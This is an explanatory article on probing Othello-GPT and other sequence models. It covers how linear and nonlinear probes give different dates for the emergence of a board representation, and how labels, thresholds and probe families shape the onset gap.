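# Why linear and nonlinear probes date the emergence of world representations differently

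## How do probes date the appearance of a world representation?

A neural network that learns to continue sequences, such as sentences or lists of moves in a game, sometimes comes to hold information about the situation that produced them, called the *world state*. For a list of moves in a board game, the world state is the position on the board, which is not part of the network's input. To find out whether a network holds the world state, researchers train a small separate classifier, called a *probe*, to predict it from the numbers inside the network. By repeating this on copies of the network saved during training, they can date when the world state first becomes readable. The date depends on the probe. A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums of the network's numbers, may succeed much later than a nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer of its own, or may never succeed.

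### Why a network might track a board

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, here, moves) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The training procedure doesn't specify what the tokens stand for.

Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at a position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A final matrix turns the last vector into scores for the next token. The network's *activations* at a given layer and position are the vector it holds there while processing an input.

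Such a network might keep track of the board because the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so a record of the position can stand in for the whole history of moves. Kenneth Li (2023) offered a parable in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow sits outside a window where two people play Othello and call out their moves. It cannot see the board, but after many games it starts calling out moves of its own, and nearly all of them are legal. One of the players then finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement. This suggests that the crow is using a record of the position, rather than only regularities such as which openings are common.

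In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs flip to that colour. When no legal move remains, the player with more discs wins.

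Flips make the board hard to work out from the moves. In a game that opens E3, D3, C4, black's E3 turns the disc on E4 black. White's D3 then turns the disc on D4 white, and black's C4 turns it black again. D4 has changed colour twice without appearing in the move list. Whether a square is occupied is much easier to work out. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it was occupied at the start or appears in the move list.

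In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its activations are vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The main version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network learns to predict a uniform distribution over the legal moves, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) puts it. All its weights started at random, including the vectors for the squares, so the network had no initial information about which squares are neighbours.

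After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02% on test sequences that were not in its training data, so the network had not simply memorized its games. Legal moves alone do not show that the network represents the board, so the researchers used probes to test for that.

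### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe for Othello takes the activations at one layer, after some number of moves, and predicts the label of one square: black, white or empty. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. A *linear probe* computes

softmax(W x)

where x is the activation vector and W is a matrix of learned weights. Each of the three labels gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in x, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. That makes 1,536 weights for each square. A *nonlinear probe* has at least one hidden layer. The one that Li and colleagues used is a two-layer perceptron (MLP):

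softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

Here W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces each negative sum with zero, and W₁ combines the results into three scores. Without ReLU, the two matrices would multiply out to a single matrix and the probe would be linear. With it, the probe can detect combinations that no weighted sum of x picks out, such as whether exactly one of two signals is present. A nonlinear probe can therefore read information in more forms than a linear probe can. It can also do more computing of its own, which causes most of the difficulty in dating representations.

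Both kinds of probe learn from examples in which the researcher knows the true board. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learn more than one game, uses a typical setup. It trains 64 separate linear classifiers, one per square, on 80% of 100,000 move sequences and tests them on the other 20%. A probe with enough weights can memorize its training examples, so researchers judge probes by *held-out accuracy*, the share of labels a probe gets right on examples it did not train on.

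Held-out accuracy still needs a baseline. In Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Labelling the Othello discs differently also changes how well a linear probe does. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) use this as one of their examples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, where they argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

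### From accuracy to a date

A probe on a finished network can show that the world state is readable there. It gives no hint of when that became true. To get a date, researchers repeat the measurement through training:

1. Save a copy of the network's weights at intervals during training. Each copy is a *checkpoint*.
2. Load one checkpoint and freeze its weights, so that training the probe cannot change them.
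3. Run a set of inputs through it and record the activations at the chosen layer, together with the true world state at each position.
4. Train a fresh probe on one part of these pairs.
5. Test the probe on the other part.
6. Do the same for every checkpoint and plot held-out accuracy against training step. The *onset* is the first checkpoint at which accuracy crosses a stated threshold.

Each checkpoint needs a newly trained probe because the way the network encodes information keeps changing during training. A probe trained at step 10,000 might fail at step 20,000 only because the same information now lies along different directions.

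Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, followed this procedure with a world state that is hidden, much like the Othello board. They trained a model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program but not in between. Every 4,000 steps (about 5% of training), they recorded the model's activations as it wrote programs, along with the robot's true position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They trained new linear and MLP probes for each snapshot and tested them on activations from a separate set of tasks.

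Studies differ in where they put the threshold. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 37 checkpoints of the open language model OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps, and defined the onset as the first checkpoint at which linear-probe accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. For a probe that tells sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman", the onset was step 1,000. The spacing of the checkpoints limits the precision of this date, because the previous checkpoint is step 0 and accuracy could have crossed 70% at any point in between.

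He, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *Learning to Read Out*. They probe the output matrix of the Pythia language models for categories of words and count a category as decodable once accuracy is at least 55%, and at least 5 points above its value at step 0, for three checkpoints in a row. Requiring three checkpoints prevents a chance result at one checkpoint from setting the date. The threshold and the amount of probe data can both change the measured onset, so a date means little without the rule used to set it.

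The *onset gap* is the training time between the nonlinear probe's onset and the linear probe's when both are run on the same checkpoints.

Every such plot should start at step 0, before any training. A probe's accuracy at that step is the *random-network baseline*. It is usually well above chance, because random weights scramble the input without destroying it. On the untrained Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe labels roughly three in four squares correctly. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found in *Subspace Chronicles* that probes for parts of speech had F1 scores above 60% on untrained language models (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). They suspect that the probes had memorized which random vector belongs to which word. For this reason, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "decodable" from "emergent". Information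 is decodable if a linear probe can extract it, and emergent from training only if the trained network beats a random network of the same architecture.

In the best-known Othello measurements, Li and colleagues probed the network only before and after training. Their results show that training made the board easier for probes to read, but not when this happened or whether one kind of probe would have succeeded earlier than the other.

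A probe's onset need not coincide with a change in the network's outputs. He et al. found that in Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses probes at each checkpoint to look for cases where the activations contain the correct answer before the model can produce it.

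### History

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without affecting the model. They worked on image classifiers and probed one of them, Inception v3, at four points in its training. They considered suggestions to use multi-layer probes premature, noting that training a linear probe is a convex problem (one without false optima) and that adding layers makes it non-convex. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, presented what they called the first study of how neural language models learn over time, and found that the models learned parts of speech before topic. They also tried a classifier with a ReLU at each stage of training, but its curves stayed nearly flat while the model was changing a great deal, so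 they measured correlations with separately trained taggers instead. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, returned to linear classifiers and applied them throughout the training of the language model ALBERT. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) named the method in *Probing Across Time*, where they tested about 62 checkpoints of another language model, RoBERTa. They dated each kind of knowledge by the number of updates it took to reach 90, 95 or 97% of the best score, an early form of the threshold rule.

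### An invented example

Suppose someone trains a network like Othello-GPT, saves seven checkpoints, and runs both linear and nonlinear probes on each. The numbers below are made up.

| Training step | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 73% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 76% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 79% |
| 40,000 | 97% | 84% |
| 80,000 | 98% | 91% |
| 160,000 | 98% | 95% |

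With a threshold of 90%, the nonlinear probe's onset is at step 10,000 and the linear probe's is at step 80,000. This onset gap of 70,000 steps leaves it unclear when the network started to represent the board.

One interpretation is that the network already represented the board by step 10,000, but in a form that no weighted sum could recover. Over the next 70,000 steps, training would have rearranged the same information until a linear probe could read it, a change called *linearization*. The linear probe's onset would then date this change in format rather than the first appearance of the board representation.

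The other explanation is that the network had not yet computed the board at step 10,000. Its activations may have held little more than basic information about the moves, such as which squares the players had used and in what order, and the nonlinear probe, trained on the true boards, may have worked out many of the flips itself. Its early accuracy would then be a *probe artifact*, meaning accuracy that comes from the probe's own computation or from simple cues in the input, and not from anything the network has computed. The network would have computed the board later, perhaps close to the linear probe's onset. The curves in the table are compatible with either explanation, and with a mixture in which the network had computed part of the board by step 10,000 and the probe filled in the rest.

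## Why did linear probes miss the Othello board that nonlinear probes found?

Linear probes missed the Othello board mainly because of how Li and colleagues labelled the squares. They trained every probe to predict whether a square was black, white or empty, which is called the *absolute target*. Later work showed that Othello-GPT instead encodes the *relative target*, which labels each square mine, yours or empty, where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Converting between the two takes a multiplication, which a small nonlinear probe can do but a linear probe cannot.

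### Results for black and white

Li and colleagues probed an untrained network, the main network trained on 20 million random legal games, and another trained on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by experts. These are the shares of squares that the probes mislabelled, from the best layer to the worst:

| Network | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
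| Trained on expert games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Training the network on random games lowered the linear probe's best error only from 26.7% to 20.4%, but lowered the nonlinear probe's from 25.4% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues repeated the measurements with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference. The network trained on expert games had far less data and was worse at the task, with an illegal move as its top prediction 5.17% of the time. The board was also harder to read from this network, even with a nonlinear probe.

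Always answering "empty" is right about 47% of the time, although a footnote in Li and colleagues' paper implies 53%. After k moves, 60 − k squares are empty, so an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty over the 59 positions that the network processes in a full game. This agrees with the 52.95% error in their main text.

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way". In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda (2023) explained that the network might instead represent some simpler features linearly, and the nonlinear probe might be computing the board from those. By Nanda's account, before anyone knew the answer, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation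 really was nonlinear.

### Results for mine and yours

Nanda came across the simpler feature while studying single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the mover's own, which makes the next square along the diagonal a legal move if it is empty.

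Nanda therefore trained one linear probe on the odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, and another on the even-numbered moves. Both worked almost perfectly, and the directions they learned for telling black from white were nearly opposite. A single linear probe trained on all the moves has to use one direction for both cases, and the two opposite directions cancel out. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues' version.

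In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) replaced the pair of probes with a single one by relabelling the boards. They called black discs "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs "mine" at even-numbered moves. In *Probing Emergent World Representations in Transformer Networks*, Chiu, Hazineh and Zhang point out that this is equivalent to using separate probes. On the same weights that Li and colleagues had studied, a linear probe reached 99.6% for the relative target but only 75.0% for the absolute target.

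Others have since obtained much the same result. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and ran linear probes on both targets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran both kinds of probe on both targets. These are the best accuracies that each group reports for a trained network:

| Study | Absolute, linear | Absolute, nonlinear | Relative, linear | Relative, nonlinear |
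|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 98.3% | – | – |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% | – |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | – | 99.5% | – |
| Garg | 74.5% | 89.2% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

Garg's figures are the most direct evidence that the choice of labels matters. The nonlinear probe beats the linear one by about 15 points when squares are labeled black or white, but the difference disappears when they are labeled mine or yours. The linear result for the mine/yours labels is also stable across the upper layers. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% to 99.5% in layers 5 to 7.

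The absolute columns vary more. Li and colleagues' linear probe scored almost five points higher than Nanda and colleagues' on the same weights, and Garg's nonlinear probe scored about nine points lower than the other two. The size of the gap on a finished network therefore depends partly on how the researcher builds and trains the probe.

The two main papers' baselines for an untrained network are not comparable. Li and colleagues' linear probe labelled 71 to 73% of squares correctly on a random network, while Nanda and colleagues report 34 to 37%. Always answering "empty" would score higher than 34 to 37%, so a linear probe could have done better on those activations. The two baselines must differ because of how the probes were trained or scored. Comparing the 99.6% accuracy on the trained network with 35% would make the effect of training the network look far larger than comparing it with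 Li and colleagues' baseline.

The rows of Nanda and colleagues' table also seem to count layers from different starting points. The relative row begins at 90.9%, almost exactly what Hazineh and colleagues found after the first layer. The absolute rows begin at 62 to 63%, about the accuracy of guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game (61.8%), and then jump at the next layer. The table above therefore compares the best value in each row, which is safer than comparing the rows layer by layer.

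### Colour as a product

The failure on black and white follows from a small piece of algebra. Let r be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is to move. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Write the disc's colour as +1 for black and −1 for white. Then the colour is the product rm:

| Player to move | r | Owner of the disc | m | Colour, rm |
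|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Mine | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | +1 | Yours | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | Mine | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | Yours | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose that the activations contain r and m as two separate signals. A linear probe chooses between black and white by comparing two scores, and the difference between the scores is itself a weighted sum, ar + bm + d. To get every case right, this sum must be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require

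a + b + d > 0 and −a − b + d > 0.

Adding them gives d > 0. The two white cases require

a − b + d < 0 and −a + b + d < 0,

and adding those gives d < 0. Since d cannot be both positive and negative, no choice of weights works. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the answer depends on whether two signals agree and neither signal is informative alone.

A nonlinear probe can solve it with four hidden units, because

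rm = (|r + m| − |r − m|) / 2.

When r and m agree, |r + m| is 2 and |r − m| is 0, so the result is +1. When they differ, the two values swap and the result is −1. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The same four units can also identify empty squares if m is 0 on those squares. Let the score for black be rm, the score for white −rm, and the score for empty (|r + m| + |r − m|) / 4, which is always 1/2. The correct colour then scores highest on an occupied square, with 1, and "empty" scores highest on an empty square, where both colours score 0.

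Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned to extract "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and take their XOR. Both features are plausibly available to the probe. Ignoring rare passes, the player to move depends only on whether the move number is odd or even, and the linear probes show that the second feature, m, is present. The accuracies are consistent with the guess but do not show what the probe's hidden units compute.

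In the simplest version of this explanation, r and m are clean signals, so four hidden units per square should be enough. But Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they gave the probe more hidden units. The real signals may be noisier. Training may also fail to find the four-unit solution even though it exists, and a wider probe may make a good solution easier to find.

The algebra assumes that the network stores colour only through r and m. Nothing prevents a network from computing the product itself and giving it a direction of its own, in which case a linear probe would find black and white easily. The poor linear results on the absolute target suggest that Othello-GPT does not do this. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a related test for duplicate copies of the board. After training a linear probe that was 99.4% accurate, the researchers removed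 the directions it used from the activations and trained another. Its accuracy was 33%, which they took to mean that the network has no second linear code for the board. (As with Nanda and colleagues' random baseline, a figure below 47% is oddly low for a trained probe, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.)

Labelling discs as mine and yours also makes sense for the network. If every disc on an Othello board changes colour, black's legal moves become white's, so one set of rules in terms of mine and yours covers both players. If the network labelled discs as black and white, it would need to learn each rule twice or take into account whose turn it was each time. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

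### Does the explanation give the right accuracy?

The explanation also predicts roughly how badly a linear probe should do on black and white. Empty squares should cause little trouble. Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as early as the first layer's attention heads. Suppose that the probe gets all the empty squares right, that they make up 46% of the total, as in Garg's data, and that its answers for colour are coin flips. Its accuracy is then

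0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73.

The observed figure is about 75% in three of the four studies.

A linear rule can do better than coin flips on an XOR problem. A rule that answers "black" only when r and m are both +1 gets three of the four cases right. That would bring the total to 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.75, or about 87%, well above anything these linear probes achieved on the absolute target.

Linear probes fall short of 87% because researchers train them to minimize cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, rather than to maximize accuracy directly. If the four cases are equally common, rm is uncorrelated with r, m and any constant, so the gradient of the loss is zero when a, b and d are all zero. The loss is convex for a linear probe, so this point is the minimum. The trained probe therefore gives black and white equal probabilities, and its choice between them is no better than chance.

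Real games do not split the discs perfectly evenly between the players, so a linear probe can do somewhat better than 73%. For example, the player who has just moved has just flipped some discs, and so tends to own more of the discs on the board. An overall accuracy of 75% implies that the probe gets about 54% of the disc colours right.

To reach the 79.6% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported, a probe would have to get the colour of about 62% of discs right, which is more than random guessing would achieve. Their probe was probably picking up other clues to colour. One available clue is who placed each disc, which Garg found is enough for 80% accuracy without working out any flips.

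### What the label does to the onset

The algebra applies at every checkpoint, although the measurements above come only from untrained and fully trained networks. As long as the network represents colour only through r and m, a linear probe for black and white will stay well below 90%, so it will never have an onset if the threshold is 90%. The nonlinear probe ends at 98% in the two original studies, so it must cross that threshold at some point. The choice of label therefore makes the onset gap on the absolute target infinite.

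Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network first encodes mine and yours at step 10,000 and does so linearly from the start. A linear probe for mine and yours would have its onset at that step, as would a nonlinear probe for black and white if it learned the conversion well. A linear probe for black and white would never have an onset. A researcher with only the black and white curves might wrongly conclude that the network held the board in a nonlinear form from step 10,000 onwards and had not yet linearized it.

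The onset also depends on the threshold. At 70%, the value Reblitz-Richardson used for sentence probes, both of Li and colleagues' probes would pass on the untrained network, so both onsets would fall at step 0. At 78%, Li and colleagues' linear probe would have an onset during training, while Nanda and colleagues' would not, even though they used the same finished weights. At 90%, Garg's nonlinear probe would have no onset for black and white either, because it reaches only 89.2% on the finished network.

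Labeling squares as mine or yours removes the infinite gap between the probes, but the linear probe could still succeed later in training than the nonlinear one. This would happen if the network first represented these labels nonlinearly and only later linearly. Both of Garg's probes succeed on these labels after training, which is compatible with such a change and also with a representation that was linear all along.

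Nanda and colleagues use an example from physics to show that the problem extends beyond Othello. They describe a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. This neuron represents squared distance linearly but distance nonlinearly. Newton's law uses squared distance, so that may be the more natural quantity for the network to store. A researcher who probed only for distance would call the representation nonlinear, as researchers who probed only for black and white did in Othello.

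### Smaller networks and other games

Linear probes can read the relative board even in very small networks. Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with one to eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. The smallest, with one layer and one head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes for mine and yours were about equally accurate after the first layer whether the network had one, four or eight layers. In the 8-layer network, their accuracy at that point was 90.8%. If the probe reads empty squares perfectly, this means it gets the colour right on roughly five in six occupied squares.

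A one-layer network with eight heads also had heads that attended only to one player's moves. This may be why the relative target becomes readable so easily, since attending to every other move is enough to collect the discs one player has placed, though not to work out all the flips. However, a network with a readable board may not rely on it. Editing the one-layer network's board representation did not change its predictions in the expected way.

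The result also holds when the rules change. *MetaOthello* includes a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, and another in which a move removes the trapped discs. Linear probes that classify squares as mine, yours or empty worked on networks trained on each variant, and on networks trained on two games at once, though somewhat less well.

The evidence from chess is mixed. Karvonen (2024), in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, applied the Othello approach to chess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) summarizes earlier work as finding that, in chess models as in Othello, linear probes succeeded when pieces were labelled mine and yours and failed when they were labelled white and black. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used white and black labels for its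 linear chess probes and still reached accuracies comparable to Karvonen's, and in some cases better.

These studies used different networks and move notations, and either could explain the different results. Chess also lacks Othello's symmetry between the colours. White's pawns move up the board and black's move down it, so swapping the colours changes which moves are legal unless the board is turned round too. This might make absolute colour more useful for a chess network to store, although these studies did not test that idea. Their results do show that a linear probe for absolute colour can work in some games, so we can't use the Othello result to predict which label will suit another network.

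### No probe curves across Othello-GPT's training

No published study appears to have run linear and nonlinear probes on a series of Othello-GPT checkpoints. Chiu and colleagues' project paper most resembles such a study because it has training curves for both networks and probes. They periodically measured the share of each network's predicted moves that were legal as it trained, but they trained the linear probes only afterwards, with the network's weights frozen. The probe curves therefore show the probes learning to read a finished network, not when the board became readable.

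Measuring a probe's accuracy at each layer of a finished network doesn't show when the network learned to represent the board, which requires measuring accuracy at checkpoints during training. In Hazineh and colleagues' finished network, the accuracy of the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" rises from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth. This rise describes how the network builds up the board while processing a single list of moves. The finished network would look the same whether it had learned the early layers' part of the calculation first or learned all the layers together.

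The Othello gap in training time is therefore inferred from the probes' accuracy at the end of training. For black and white labels, the inference is fairly secure at a threshold of 90%, because the nonlinear probes in the two original papers must cross it during training and the linear probes end far below it. For mine and yours labels, the final accuracies don't show which probe crosses 90% first. Both might cross it at the same checkpoint, or the nonlinear probe might cross it many thousands of steps earlier.

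## How much of the gap follows from the definitions alone?

If each probe is as accurate as its type allows, the definitions rule out the linear probe crossing 90% first, even though the final accuracies for the mine and yours labels might seem to allow it. A nonlinear probe succeeding first is therefore no evidence about how the network represents the board. Only the length of the gap can be evidence, and that depends partly on the researcher's choices.

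### The nonlinear probe cannot come second

A nonlinear probe can copy any linear probe exactly. For each label, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, s, and every number satisfies s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). A nonlinear probe therefore needs only two hidden units per label, one for ReLU(s) and one for ReLU(−s), or six for three labels. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) applies the same identity to a whole vector, recovering x by subtracting ReLU(−x) from ReLU(x). For Othello-GPT's 512 activations, this takes 1,024 hidden units, and the same layer can be used to copy any linear probe.

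Let L(t) be the highest accuracy that any linear probe can reach at checkpoint t, and N(t) the highest that any nonlinear probe can reach. Since the linear probes are all available to the nonlinear family,

N(t) ≥ L(t) at every checkpoint.

Suppose the linear probe's onset at a given threshold is checkpoint t*. Then L(t*) is at or above the threshold, so N(t*) is too. The nonlinear probe therefore reached the threshold at t* or earlier, and the onset gap cannot be negative.

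This proof uses no facts about the network, so it would hold even if the activations were random numbers. It also doesn't require accuracy to rise steadily. It still holds under a rule like He and colleagues', which requires three good checkpoints in a row, as long as the same accuracy threshold applies to both probes.

The proof requires both probes to use the same activations and labels. In Nanda and colleagues' results, where the labels differ, the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would have an onset at a 99% threshold, but the nonlinear probe for "black" and "white" would not.

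A threshold set relative to each probe's own best score, like those Liu and colleagues used, also breaks the guarantee. Suppose both probes start at 50% accuracy. The linear probe reaches 60% by step 1,000 and then stops improving, while the nonlinear probe reaches 70% at step 1,000 and 100% at step 10,000. The linear probe is halfway through its rise at 55%, before step 1,000, and the nonlinear probe is halfway at 75%, after step 1,000. A halfway threshold therefore puts the linear probe first, although it is never more accurate than the nonlinear probe.

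### An unrestricted probe succeeds at step 0

Enlarging the family of nonlinear probes can move its onset earlier but never later. In the limit, a probe that can compute any function has its onset before training begins.

The reason comes from information theory. The mutual information between the board B and the activations A is

I(B; A) = H(B) − H(B | A),

where H(B) is the uncertainty about the board, in bits, and H(B | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The data-processing inequality states that no function c can increase this quantity:

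I(B; c(A)) ≤ I(B; A).

The activations A are a function of the list of moves M, so they cannot contain more information about the board B than the moves do. If no two lists of moves produce the same activations, the activations cannot contain less either, because some function then recovers M from A, and applying the inequality to that function gives I(B; M) ≤ I(B; A). The two quantities are therefore equal. Since the moves determine the board, both equal H(B) at every checkpoint where different lists of moves produce different activations.

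Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) used this argument in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* to show that the activations of the language model BERT contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They assumed that different sentences give different activations, which they considered a mild assumption.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for transformers of the type used in language models. Their argument for an untrained network runs as follows:

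1. Take two different inputs and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights.
2. The network's operations are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two inputs. For example, an attention head can look at the first position where they differ and copy the token there.
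4. Random weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of giving the two inputs the same activations. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, so the same is true of all pairs together.

They also showed that gradient descent preserves this property for any finite number of steps, provided the step sizes are between 0 and 1. A step can change the shape of the distribution of possible weights, but it cannot concentrate the distribution on a set of measure zero.

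The theorem covers the final layer's activations at the last position. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended it to each layer separately. Both proofs assume exact real numbers and smooth activation functions such as GELU, so they don't cover networks with ReLU units. Someone can still create collisions deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical vectors.

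Rounding in real computers seems to matter little. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. In samples from LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, Von Strauss found none at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured how well separated its activations were during training. The separation showed no systematic drift after correcting for the overall size of the activations.

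For Othello, an unrestricted probe could be a lookup table that maps the activations for every legal sequence of moves to the resulting board. The table would be correct at step 0, so the probe's onset would be step 0 at any threshold. The gap between the two probes would then equal the linear probe's onset time, which is the largest gap possible. A researcher could get as close to this gap as desired by making the nonlinear probe more powerful. A single hidden layer is enough in principle, since a wide enough one can approximate any continuous function.

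Nobody could train such a table from examples, because it needs an entry for every game. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the related point that the activations uniquely determine the input, and the difficulty is in computing it. Nikolaou and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for this, but it needs the network and the activations at every position. It recovers one token at a time by running the network on each candidate and checking which one matches the activations. An Othello probe gets the activations at only one position and can't run the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) likewise distinguish between proving that a powerful map exists and learning it from limited data, although they did fit some powerful maps to random networks.

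Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of the mutual information. That is sound advice for estimating mutual information, but it can't help date a representation, because the mutual information doesn't change during training. They acknowledged that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the network's representations, and they urged researchers to find a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

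### Information relative to a probe family

One such definition comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They measure the information that a particular family of predictors can use. Let V be the family, for example all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about Y when a member of V sees X is

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)].

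Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct answer after seeing X. The expression is the average cross-entropy loss of the best predictor in the family. (The infimum, inf, covers cases where predictors can get arbitrarily close to the best value without reaching it.) The *V-information* is the improvement over predicting without X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

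If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only simpler ones, the two can differ greatly. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computation, but almost no usable information for one who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, so computation can increase V-information, which the data-processing inequality forbids for mutual information. Training a network can likewise increase the information about the board that a linear probe can use, even though the mutual information was at its maximum from the start.

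Suppose the activations contain only whose turn it is in Othello and whether a disc belongs to that player, with all four combinations equally common. The best linear probe for the disc's colour can only guess, so its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the activations, and the linear V-information is 0 bits. The four-unit nonlinear probe can bring the loss on the same activations arbitrarily close to zero, so its V-information is 1 bit.

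An onset can now be written as

t_V(θ) = the first checkpoint t at which I_V(Aₜ → B) ≥ θ,

where Aₜ is the activations at checkpoint t and θ is a threshold in bits. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family never increases H_V(Y | X). If every probe has a bias term (a constant added to each score), each family can also match the label frequencies without looking at the activations, so H_V(Y | ∅) is the same for all of them. The larger family therefore has at least as much V-information and an onset at least as early. A family that always ignores the activations never has an onset, and the unrestricted family has one at step 0. Linear probes and small MLPs fall somewhere in between.

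This means we can't say when the board became readable without stating a probe family and a threshold, in addition to the details that Lee and colleagues ask for.

*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) tracked a similar quantity through training, using a small nonlinear network as the decoder. In one task, the researchers trained networks to output only a coarse label, and the networks' usable information about the semantically important part of the input rose and then fell. A first crossing therefore need not mark a permanent change, and a study that reports only the onset could miss a later decline.

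### How thresholds create gaps

Even with the probe family fixed, the date can change a great deal with the threshold. Imagine a label with two equally likely values, +1 and −1. At training step t, a linear probe finds a direction along which the activations equal the label times t/1000, plus random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is then t/1000, and the probe guesses the label from the sign. It is right whenever the noise is too small to flip the sign, so its accuracy is

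Φ(t/1000),

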